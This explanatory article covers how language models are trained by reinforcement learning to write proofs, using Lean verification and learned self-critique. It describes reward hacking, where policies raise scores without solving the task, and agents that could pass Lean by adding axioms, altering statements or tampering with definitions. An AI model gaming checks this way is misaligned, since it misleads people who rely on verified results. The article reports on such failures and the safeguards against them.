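# Formal Verification and Self-Critique in Training AI to Reason on Hard-to-Check Problems

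## Why does reasoning training need answers that can be checked?

Formal verification and self-critique are two ways of training a language model to reason about problems that have no answer key. A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to imitate a very large amount of human writing. To make it good at mathematics or programming, they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

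That stage depends entirely on the score. A program can score the answer to a sum, but for a proof, a legal opinion or a research plan there is no answer to look up. Formal verification and self-critique both try to get past that limit. In formal verification, a program checks a proof that the model has written as code. In self-critique, a model assesses reasoning in ordinary language, including its own.

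### Sixteen attempts at one problem

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an early reasoning model, sets out the training loop in full. At each step the policy (the model in training) receives 32 questions and writes 16 separate solutions to each. The solutions differ because the model draws its fragments at random. A program then rewards each solution, and the procedure compares that reward with the rest of the group:

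advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the 16 rewards spread around their average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets about −0.58. The procedure raises the probability of the text in the four right solutions and lowers it for the other twelve, in proportion to these advantages and within limits on how much one step can change the model. Every line of a solution gets the same advantage, whether or not that line was good.

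| Right out of 16 | Group average | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the contrast between the right and wrong solutions, so the signal is strongest when half the attempts succeed.

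They also give the chance of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's success rate on the problem and G is the size of the group. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 85% of groups of 16 will be unanimous and teach it nothing. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised the model's score from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

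So the reward has to distinguish between attempts at the same problem. A score that is sensible on average but the same for every attempt is useless here.

### What the final-answer reward achieved

When a program does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, it usually uses a final-answer reward, which a solution earns if its last line matches a known answer, regardless of the steps before it. DeepSeek's model had to put its answer in a box so that a simple rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the model's code. DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it no worked human solutions at this stage. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For these reasoning tasks, the company chose not to use a second neural network as the judge because it had seen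 such judges lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Even contest maths problems had to be adapted to make their answers easy to check. The answers come as fractions, roots and formulas, which programs parse unreliably. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This produced about 17,000 problems that were trivial to mark.

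By 2025, math contests with numerical answers were almost too easy to be useful tests of the best models. *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation project, described two older problem sets, GSM8K and MATH, as largely saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that several models scored above 95% on the first thirteen problems of the 2025 AIME papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69% on the last two, which are the hardest. It solved each of them at least once in four tries, so its weakness was reliability.

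Models have since progressed to research questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena retired its competition tests and began drawing questions from newly published papers. On the August to October 2026 editions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to between 90% and 97% of the questions. Difficulty alone no longer prevents models from solving a problem, at least when it has a definite answer.

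### What a matching answer leaves out

A correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek report about proofs, gives this as one of two fundamental limits of the final-answer reward. For example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out both sixes and write 1/4. The answer is right, so the reward is 1, and training makes the crossing-out more likely. This habit will fail on other fractions and lose its reward there. Habits that usually work, such as trying a few small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming that it holds, are more worrying because a final-answer reward rarely penalizes them.

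The other limit is that a proof has no final answer to compare with a known one. The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. A valid solution shows that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any number that divides both the top and the bottom must divide 1. An invalid solution might test every n up to 100 and conclude that the claim holds for all n. Both end with the statement given in the problem. A program that checked only the last line would give all 16 attempts the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

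Shao and colleagues report that models that had learned from final answers still often wrote invalid proofs in late 2025. When asked to check proofs, these models often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws.

The IMO, a yearly contest for pre-university students, shows how people mark such work. Contestants attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Markers give each of the six problems a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad*, only a complete, correct proof earns full credit. Partial progress can earn some points, but a bare numerical answer earns little or nothing. The IMO reports that only a few of the more than 600 contestants solve all six problems in a given year, and sometimes none do. About half the contestants win a medal, and roughly one in twelve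 wins gold.

### From arithmetic to long-term plans

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely follows true quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Problems lose these properties roughly in the following order.

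| Kind of problem | Example | What can check an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Multiply 417 by 386 | A calculator, instantly |
| Code with tests | Sort a list of names | The tests, in seconds, though they miss any fault they do not cover |
| Olympiad proofs | Show that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) never simplifies | A trained marker, with some effort |
| Research mathematics | Show that 840 equal spheres can touch a central one in twelve dimensions in infinitely many different arrangements | A few specialists, sometimes over months |
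| Legal or medical advice | Decide whether a patient should stop a blood thinner before surgery | Experts, who may disagree |
| Long-term plans | Choose a country's energy policy for twenty years | Events, once, long afterwards |

The spheres come from one of Dekoninck and colleagues' test questions. The same project's numerical questions come from equally advanced papers, but a program can mark them in a moment, which shows that the order depends on the check a task demands. The order is also not quite the same as the difference in effort between solving and checking. Wei points out that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, though a computer can do that work with almost no computing power.

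Tasks lower in the table are slow to check, and people also agree less on what counts as a good answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that open-ended tasks may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Human judges could in principle score every attempt, but they run out of time as the attempts get longer and more specialized. Plans come last because a model can hardly practise them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says a training environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start again, make many attempts and get a score for each. A twenty-year energy policy meets none of these conditions. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years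 to test.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which says that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, and models have solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to mark is unlikely to become popular, so few people were counting failures on hard-to-verify tasks. The arithmetic of the group gives a firmer reason to believe something like the law, because the update has no useful direction when the score cannot separate a better attempt from a worse one.

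A task's place in the table can change, though, if someone does the work once, in advance, to make every later check easy. An answer key lets a grader check a contest problem by comparing answers, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it.

### The generation-verification gap

Checking a finished sudoku can be much faster than filling one in. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging solutions than at producing them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a simple test for it: the gap is positive if the model picks a right answer out of several candidates more often than it produces one in a single attempt.

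Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a more general quantity that also covers a separate judge:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes solutions, g is the model that judges them, and J is the true average quality of the solutions. In the earlier group of 16 attempts, four were right, so J(f) is 0.25. If the judge accepts six attempts and three of them are right, the quality of the accepted set is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. A judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero. A judge that accepts confident wrong answers more readily than hesitant right ones has a negative gap, and training f on the solutions it accepts would make f worse.

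The gap does not always exist. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers to school and competition mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B showed no positive gap under almost any grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the amount of computation used in a model's original training.

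The term also covers different kinds of gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates recognising a fact from recalling it, checking a solution from computing it, and appreciating good prose from writing it. Proofs belong in the second category, where the gap comes from the time search takes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with an exact checker can already solve the problem by proposing candidates and testing each one, so solving differs from checking in how long it takes. Whether this search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question. With an approximate judge, the same procedure raises the expected quality of the chosen answer but doesn't guarantee it.

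### Two ways to supply the check

In formal verification, the policy writes its proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof, and the policy earns its reward when the kernel accepts. This moves an olympiad proof most of the way up the table towards arithmetic. The gap doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs of the statement as written. But someone has to translate the problem into code without changing its meaning, and the policy has to find an acceptable proof occasionally, or every attempt in every group fails.

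The self-critique approach keeps proofs in ordinary language and trains a model to judge them. Shao and colleagues train one language model to grade proofs, using marks from mathematical experts, and then use its grades as the reward for a model that writes them. They also train the writer to assess its own proof and repair any faults it finds before submitting it. Since the approach needs no formal language, it extends to law or medicine, where the judge can score a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys such rubrics. With this approach, the gap between producing and checking answers must exist within the models, and it must last as the policy improves and its mistakes become harder to see. Shao and colleagues say the lack of this gap was holding back proof-writing in ordinary language.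 If the judge passes every fluent proof, all sixteen attempts get the same mark and the policy learns nothing. A judge that consistently misses certain errors does more harm, because its marks do differ and training moves the policy towards those errors.

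## How does a proof assistant train a model to reason?

Most recent AI provers use the proof assistant Lean, and a very small proof is enough to show how it works.

### A proof in four lines

This code proves that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, P and Q, and a hypothesis, `h`, that both are true (∧ means "and"). The claim to prove, Q ∧ P, comes just before `:= by`. The other three lines are tactics, commands that each move the proof forward by a step. Lean keeps a list of the remaining goals and updates it after every tactic.

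| After this line | Goals left to prove |
|---|---|
| The statement | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.right` | P |
| `exact h.left` | None |

The tactic `constructor` splits an "and" into its two halves. The second half of the hypothesis, `h.right`, is a proof of Q, so it closes the first goal. If the author wrote `h.left` instead, Lean would report an error on that line, because `h.left` proves P and the goal is Q. An author who can't prove a step yet can write `sorry`, a placeholder for the missing proof, and continue with the rest.

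As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a single data structure that holds the whole argument. Here the term is the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. Lean's kernel then checks that this term proves the statement. Some tactics are complex programs that search for a proof by themselves, and they can have bugs. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that this is tolerable because a proof is accepted only if the tactic's output passes the kernel's check.

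### Proving as a single-player game

Like a game, Lean therefore has positions, legal moves and an unmistakable win. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best documented system that exploits this. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues modelled it on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

In AlphaProof's game, the state is the current list of hypotheses and goals, and an action is one tactic, both written as plain text. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, and the game ends when the system completes a proof or runs out of computing budget. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. A proof that needs ten more tactics has a return of −10, so the shortest proof has the highest return.

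When a tactic splits the proof, as `constructor` did, the return follows the longest branch:

return = −1 + (lowest return among the subgoals)

The four-line proof contains three tactics but has a return of −2 from the start, because the return counts only the longest branch. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over adding up all the branches to encourage splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. For example, a proof that splits into branches of nine tactics and one has a return of −10, while a proof that splits into two branches of five has a return of −6. Both contain eleven tactics, including the split itself.

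A neural network with 3 billion parameters plays the game. It takes the state as input and outputs a policy, which proposes tactics, and a value, which estimates the return. Estimating the return amounts to estimating how many tactics remain on the longest branch.

The network's first guess is often wrong, so AlphaProof surrounds it with a tree search. Each round starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics down to a state that the search has not yet expanded. There it samples six tactics from the network and runs them in Lean. It discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. Finally it carries the network's value for the new state back up the path, correcting the estimates along the way. To choose a path, the search picks the tactic *a* in state *s* with the highest score:

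score = Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(total visits to s's tactics) / (visits to a + 1)

Q is close to 1 when the proof looks nearly finished. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, it is about 0.91 when ten steps remain and 0.75 when thirty remain. π is the policy's probability for the tactic, and c and τ control how much the search explores. The second term is large for tactics that the policy favours but the search has seldom tried, so the search eventually tries neglected ones too.

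When a proof splits into subgoals, AlphaProof's search replaces Q with 1 − Q and works first on the subgoal that looks hardest. All the subgoals must be proved, so proving the easy ones is wasted effort if the hard one is impossible. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state, whereas a chess program has to commit to each move.

### Eighty million problems

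DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (text fragments) of code and mathematics. It then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. Fine-tuning taught the network Lean's syntax and the habits of expert users, and took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed a steady supply of new theorems to prove, but people had written only a tiny share of the world's maths problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements, a task called autoformalization, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. When AlphaProof could prove that the model's translation of a problem was equivalent to an expert's, that translation became a new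 training example, and the collection grew to about 70,000.

The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Its translations of 50 representative IMO problems were correct 60% of the time. Mistranslated problems can still be used for training, because each is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. In half of its attempts, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement.

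According to Hubert and colleagues, a scheduler chose which statements to attempt, giving full weight to new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. Statements still unproved after at least eight attempts got a tenth of that weight, and those it had proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth. The scheduler dropped disproved statements. The search budget started at 250 rounds and grew by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. Like *DAPO*'s filter, the weighting favours problems whose outcome is uncertain.

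Unlike the group comparison described earlier, AlphaProof's training keeps only successful proofs and disproofs. From these, the policy learns to predict the tactic used in each state, and the value function learns to predict the return. Because training discards failed attempts, nothing directly lowers the probability of a bad tactic. The network improves through a cycle in which the search finds proofs that the network alone would have missed, the network learns to imitate them, and the next search starts with better guesses.

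This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The translation work took about another 100,000 TPU-days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more rounds.

Some of the resulting proofs look strange. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's solution, which has two tactics. One introduces a standard inequality between weighted averages from Mathlib. The other passes the result, along with some cubes of differences, to `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of polynomial inequalities. A reward of −1 per tactic encourages this style because the penalty is the same however much a tactic does.

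DeepMind did not release AlphaProof's training data or runnable code. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt its method in *NanoProof*, using open resources and less than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. They trained a small network from scratch, then ran the reinforcement learning for 45 hours on eight graphics processors. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F, a test set of 244 problems drawn mainly from school-level contests. AlphaProof solves 96.3% of a corrected version of miniF2F with two minutes of search per problem. The method therefore works at a modest scale, but NanoProof does not reach the level that olympiad problems require.

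### Training on a single problem

When a long search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof trains further on that one problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model receives the formal statement and writes variants of it, guided by 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant. The variants include simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas (intermediate results), and analogous problems. A program adds more by systematically changing hypotheses or goals. The most promising variants are then used to generate others, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands of statements related to the original theorem.

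AlphaProof then runs its ordinary training loop on this collection, including the target. The network learns from its successes on the easier variants and gradually specializes in that one problem. Training on the target stops when AlphaProof proves it.

Hubert and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The IMO set excluded geometry, which Mathlib covered poorly at the time.

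| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points to the result of the 12-hour search on both of the harder sets, but it also used a thousand times as much computing. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10 to 12 points. Hubert and colleagues do not report a search with a budget of 500 TPU-days, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain came from learning from variants and how much came from the extra computing.

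The gains were also uneven. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO number theory problems and 73% of the algebra, but only 20% of the combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator had also been weakest in combinatorics, where it got a third of its test problems right, compared with 81% in algebra, so poorer training problems may partly explain the gap.

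### Writing the whole proof

AlphaProof receives the updated goals after every tactic. Other systems write an entire proof before sending it to Lean, so the model has to infer how each tactic changes the goals, as Kripner and Straka point out. But this approach lets developers use a large language model with little modification, and the model can reason in ordinary language before it writes any code.

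Reasoning before writing the proof helps. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave their largest model 8,192 attempts per problem with and without this reasoning. It solved 78.3% of miniF2F when it wrote Lean code directly and 88.9% when it reasoned first, with outputs about nine times as long. It would be dubious to count a problem as solved after one success in thousands of attempts if the judge were fallible, because it might pick a wrong proof. With Lean's kernel checking the proofs, one success is enough, and the failed attempts only use computing time.

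Ren and colleagues began with expert iteration, which is simpler than reinforcement learning with group comparisons. In each round, the current model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved. Lean checks the attempts, and the developers add the accepted proofs to the training set and train a new model on the enlarged set. AlphaProof's main loop is broadly similar but uses tree search instead of repeated sampling.

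Expert iteration stalls on any theorem that the model never proves. The answer is to cut such theorems into pieces. The 1959 IMO problem about (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) shows what a cut looks like:

```lean
theorem imo_1959_p1 (n : ℕ) :
    Nat.gcd (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) = 1 := by
  have key : 3 * (14 * n + 3) = 2 * (21 * n + 4) + 1 := by sorry
  sorry
```

The statement is that the fraction's numerator and denominator have a greatest common divisor of 1. The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and each `sorry` marks a gap. The first gap is simple algebra, which the tactic `ring` can close. The second is to prove the conclusion using `key` as a hypothesis, which is easier than the original problem.

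Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, plan each proof in words and write a sketch of this kind. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then worked on the gaps one at a time. When it filled them all, the pieces formed a complete proof of a theorem that the prover could not prove in a single attempt. A few hundred of these proofs, combined with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, were the large model's first examples of how to turn a plan into code. The model then trained by reinforcement learning, making 32 attempts per theorem and receiving a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. Its proofs often departed from its plan, so early in training the developers also penalized proofs that left out the planned steps.

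Models can also learn from Lean's error messages. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to use the messages from a failed proof to repair it. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of repair raised their larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a Lean collection of Putnam problems, the number solved rose from 43 to 57. Repair probably helped more on the harder set because long proofs give more opportunities for a small slip in an otherwise sound argument.

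Lin and colleagues also used the attempts that could not be repaired. A Lean tactic called `extract_goal` turns each goal left open in a failed proof into a new theorem, usually an easier one. The new theorem may be false, so they added both it and its negation to the training set. Even without repair, their model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, slightly higher than the 82.4% scored by DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters and the same number of attempts.

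Training on successes eventually made the model's attempts too similar. Late in training, it was therefore less likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, though more likely to solve it on the first. Averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the starting model restored some of the variety.

In *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance's first system of this kind, the model states and proves lemmas before it attempts the main theorem, and a shared pool keeps each proven lemma for later attempts. The model needed 8,192 attempts at Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO without repair, but a budget equivalent to between 64 and 256 attempts was enough when it could repair its failed proofs. For the hardest problems, the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days, it may have thousands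 of small facts to use.

Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), sends Lean one lemma at a time, a step larger than AlphaProof's single tactics but smaller than a whole proof, and keeps the lemmas that pass. The model can also search Mathlib or run a calculation in Python. The reward is 1 for a completed proof and −1 otherwise. Over about 1,000 training steps, the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

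A separate model writes the sketches for this system, and its training combines formal verification with a learned judge. Lean checks that a sketch is well formed and that its lemmas would imply the theorem. Language models judge, partly against a rubric, whether each unproved lemma is true and whether it is easier than the original problem, which Lean cannot check. A sketch earns a reward of 1 only if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and scores at least 0.7 for quality. One lemma that the judge considers false is enough for the sketch to be rejected. The judge can be wrong, but a bad sketch only wastes effort, because the kernel still has to accept the finished proof.

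### When every attempt fails

The policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and on hard theorems most groups do. If one attempt in a thousand produces a proof, about 97% of groups of 32 contain none. Developers avoid this by selecting which theorems to train on. Ren and colleagues trained only on theorems that their model could already prove sometimes. Lin and colleagues used those with a success rate above zero and no higher than 75%. This selection lets the model keep learning, but it excludes the hardest theorems from training unless developers add subgoals or variants of them.

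Training can also use more information from each failed proof. Lean's output shows which tactics had errors, so a program can tell how far the proof got before the first error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this information to assign a reward to every tactic.

| Position of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| In a proof that Lean accepts | 1 |
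| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| At the first error, or anywhere after it | −0.1 |

Everything after the first error counts as failed because it builds on an invalid step. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average pass rate from these rewards and add the result to the usual advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name and so sets the direction of the next step.

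When every attempt in a group fails, the usual advantage is zero for all of them, but the tactic rewards still differ. Training penalizes the tactics from the first error onwards twice as much as the valid ones before it. The small penalty on valid tactics seems sensible, because a step can be legal without helping to complete the proof. A positive reward might teach the policy to pad failing proofs with harmless steps.

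The measured gains are small. Kim and Yun started from STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters that solves 56.7% of miniF2F in 64 attempts. Training with only the pass/fail reward added 1.2 points, and adding the tactic rewards brought the gain to 2.5 points. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the combined reward added 1.4 points with 32 attempts and nothing with 64. Tactic rewards alone barely changed the miniF2F score, so the policy still needs the pass/fail reward.

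In a control experiment, Kim and Yun gave valid and failed tactics the same penalty. The miniF2F scores hardly changed, rising slightly with 32 attempts and falling slightly with 64, so the distinction between good and bad steps cannot account for much of the improvement on that benchmark. The ProofNet scores fell by about a point. Unlike the strongest provers, Kim and Yun's models wrote Lean code without first reasoning in ordinary language, and they leave open how to design such rewards for long reasoning.

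### From miniF2F to PutnamBench

miniF2F, introduced in 2021, was the standard measure of progress for four years. The table combines figures from Hubert et al., Ren et al., Lin et al. and *Seed-Prover*.

| System | Year | Budget per problem | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with expert iteration | 2022 | – | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 2022 | 64 × 5,000 search steps | 41.0% |
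| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 2024 | 256 × 32 × 600 search steps | 65.9% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 2025 | 8,192 whole proofs | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 8,192 whole proofs | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 1,024 whole proofs, each with up to two repairs | 92.6% |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | Repeated repair of proofs and lemmas | 99.6% |
| AlphaProof | 2025 | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% |

A score of 99.6% leaves one problem of the 244 unsolved. The trend is clear, but the rows are not directly comparable. A search step takes much less computation than a whole proof, and a whole proof takes much more with pages of reasoning than without. The systems also used different versions of Lean and of the test set, some of which corrected faulty statements. The difficulty of a benchmark problem also depends partly on Lean. Some of the hardest problems for Seed-Prover were school contest questions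 that are fairly easy to solve in words but awkward in Lean, where even counting the roots of a polynomial takes work.

PutnamBench remained challenging for only a little longer. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard as of January 2026, when the full set had 672 problems.

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
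| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover, limit of $100 | 500 | $23 on average |
| Aleph Prover, limit of $1,400 | 668 | $68 on average |

The first and last rows are less than a year apart. *Numina Fuse* (2026) reports that several systems had solved all 672 problems by August and September 2026. Old contest problems may have leaked into training data, so new ones are a useful check. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam within nine hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, each proved all 12.

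Seed-Prover 1.5 did worse on more advanced mathematics. In December 2025, it solved 80% of FATE-H, a set of 100 problems at the level of graduate courses, and 33% of FATE-X, a set of 100 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. It searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H, compared with once or twice on Putnam problems, since advanced proofs depend much more on finding the right existing theorem.

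At the research level, that theorem may not be in the library. *AutoformBench* (2026), released in November, instructs the agent to build any missing theory itself, without adding axioms or changing the statement it has to prove. If the agent reports failure before using a tenth of its budget, an automatic message tells it to keep working.

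## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and what does it leave open?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. This holds only if the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, and few mathematicians object to any of them. But an agent could satisfy Lean without solving the problem by adding axioms or altering the statement, so *AutoformBench* forbids both. Jiang and colleagues stress that acceptance also leaves open whether the statement captures the intended theorem, and whether the result is new or important.

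In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turns these limits into four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially AI-written code.

| Question | What can go wrong | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the original? | The code states a different claim | Read the statement and the definitions it uses |
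| Does the code compile? | It needs another version of Lean, or a bigger computer | Compile it |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | It contains a placeholder or an extra axiom | List the axioms and compare the statements |
| Does the code exploit a kernel bug? | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Recheck the proof with other kernels |

### A false Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles

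Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version equivalent to this one, where ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the natural numbers and ¬ means "not":

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ¬ (a^n + b^n = c^n)
```

The claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ compiles in Lean because it is well formed. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a and b to be positive would fix it.

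This slip does little harm to someone who wants a proof, since none exists. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the hypotheses included both n ≥ 3 and n < 3, no number would satisfy them. The theorem would then hold because there were no cases to check, and a short proof would pass the kernel. Real slips are usually subtler. Some come from Lean's conventions, under which subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, as does dividing any number by zero.

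A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the Fermat error quickly. Other statements take far longer to read because Mathlib lacks the concepts they need. In November 2026, according to Buzzard, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, including those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional entries on the list. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

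Buzzard's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that wrongly let extra groups onto the list would only weaken the statement, and the proof wouldn't reveal the error.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows the same problem on a small scale with seven short files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and a sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime. Three of these six work by tampering with definitions or types. These three pass every kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the tampering.

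A statement can also be accurate but not the one a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

### Placeholders and extra axioms

Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unfamiliar code can delete a user's files.

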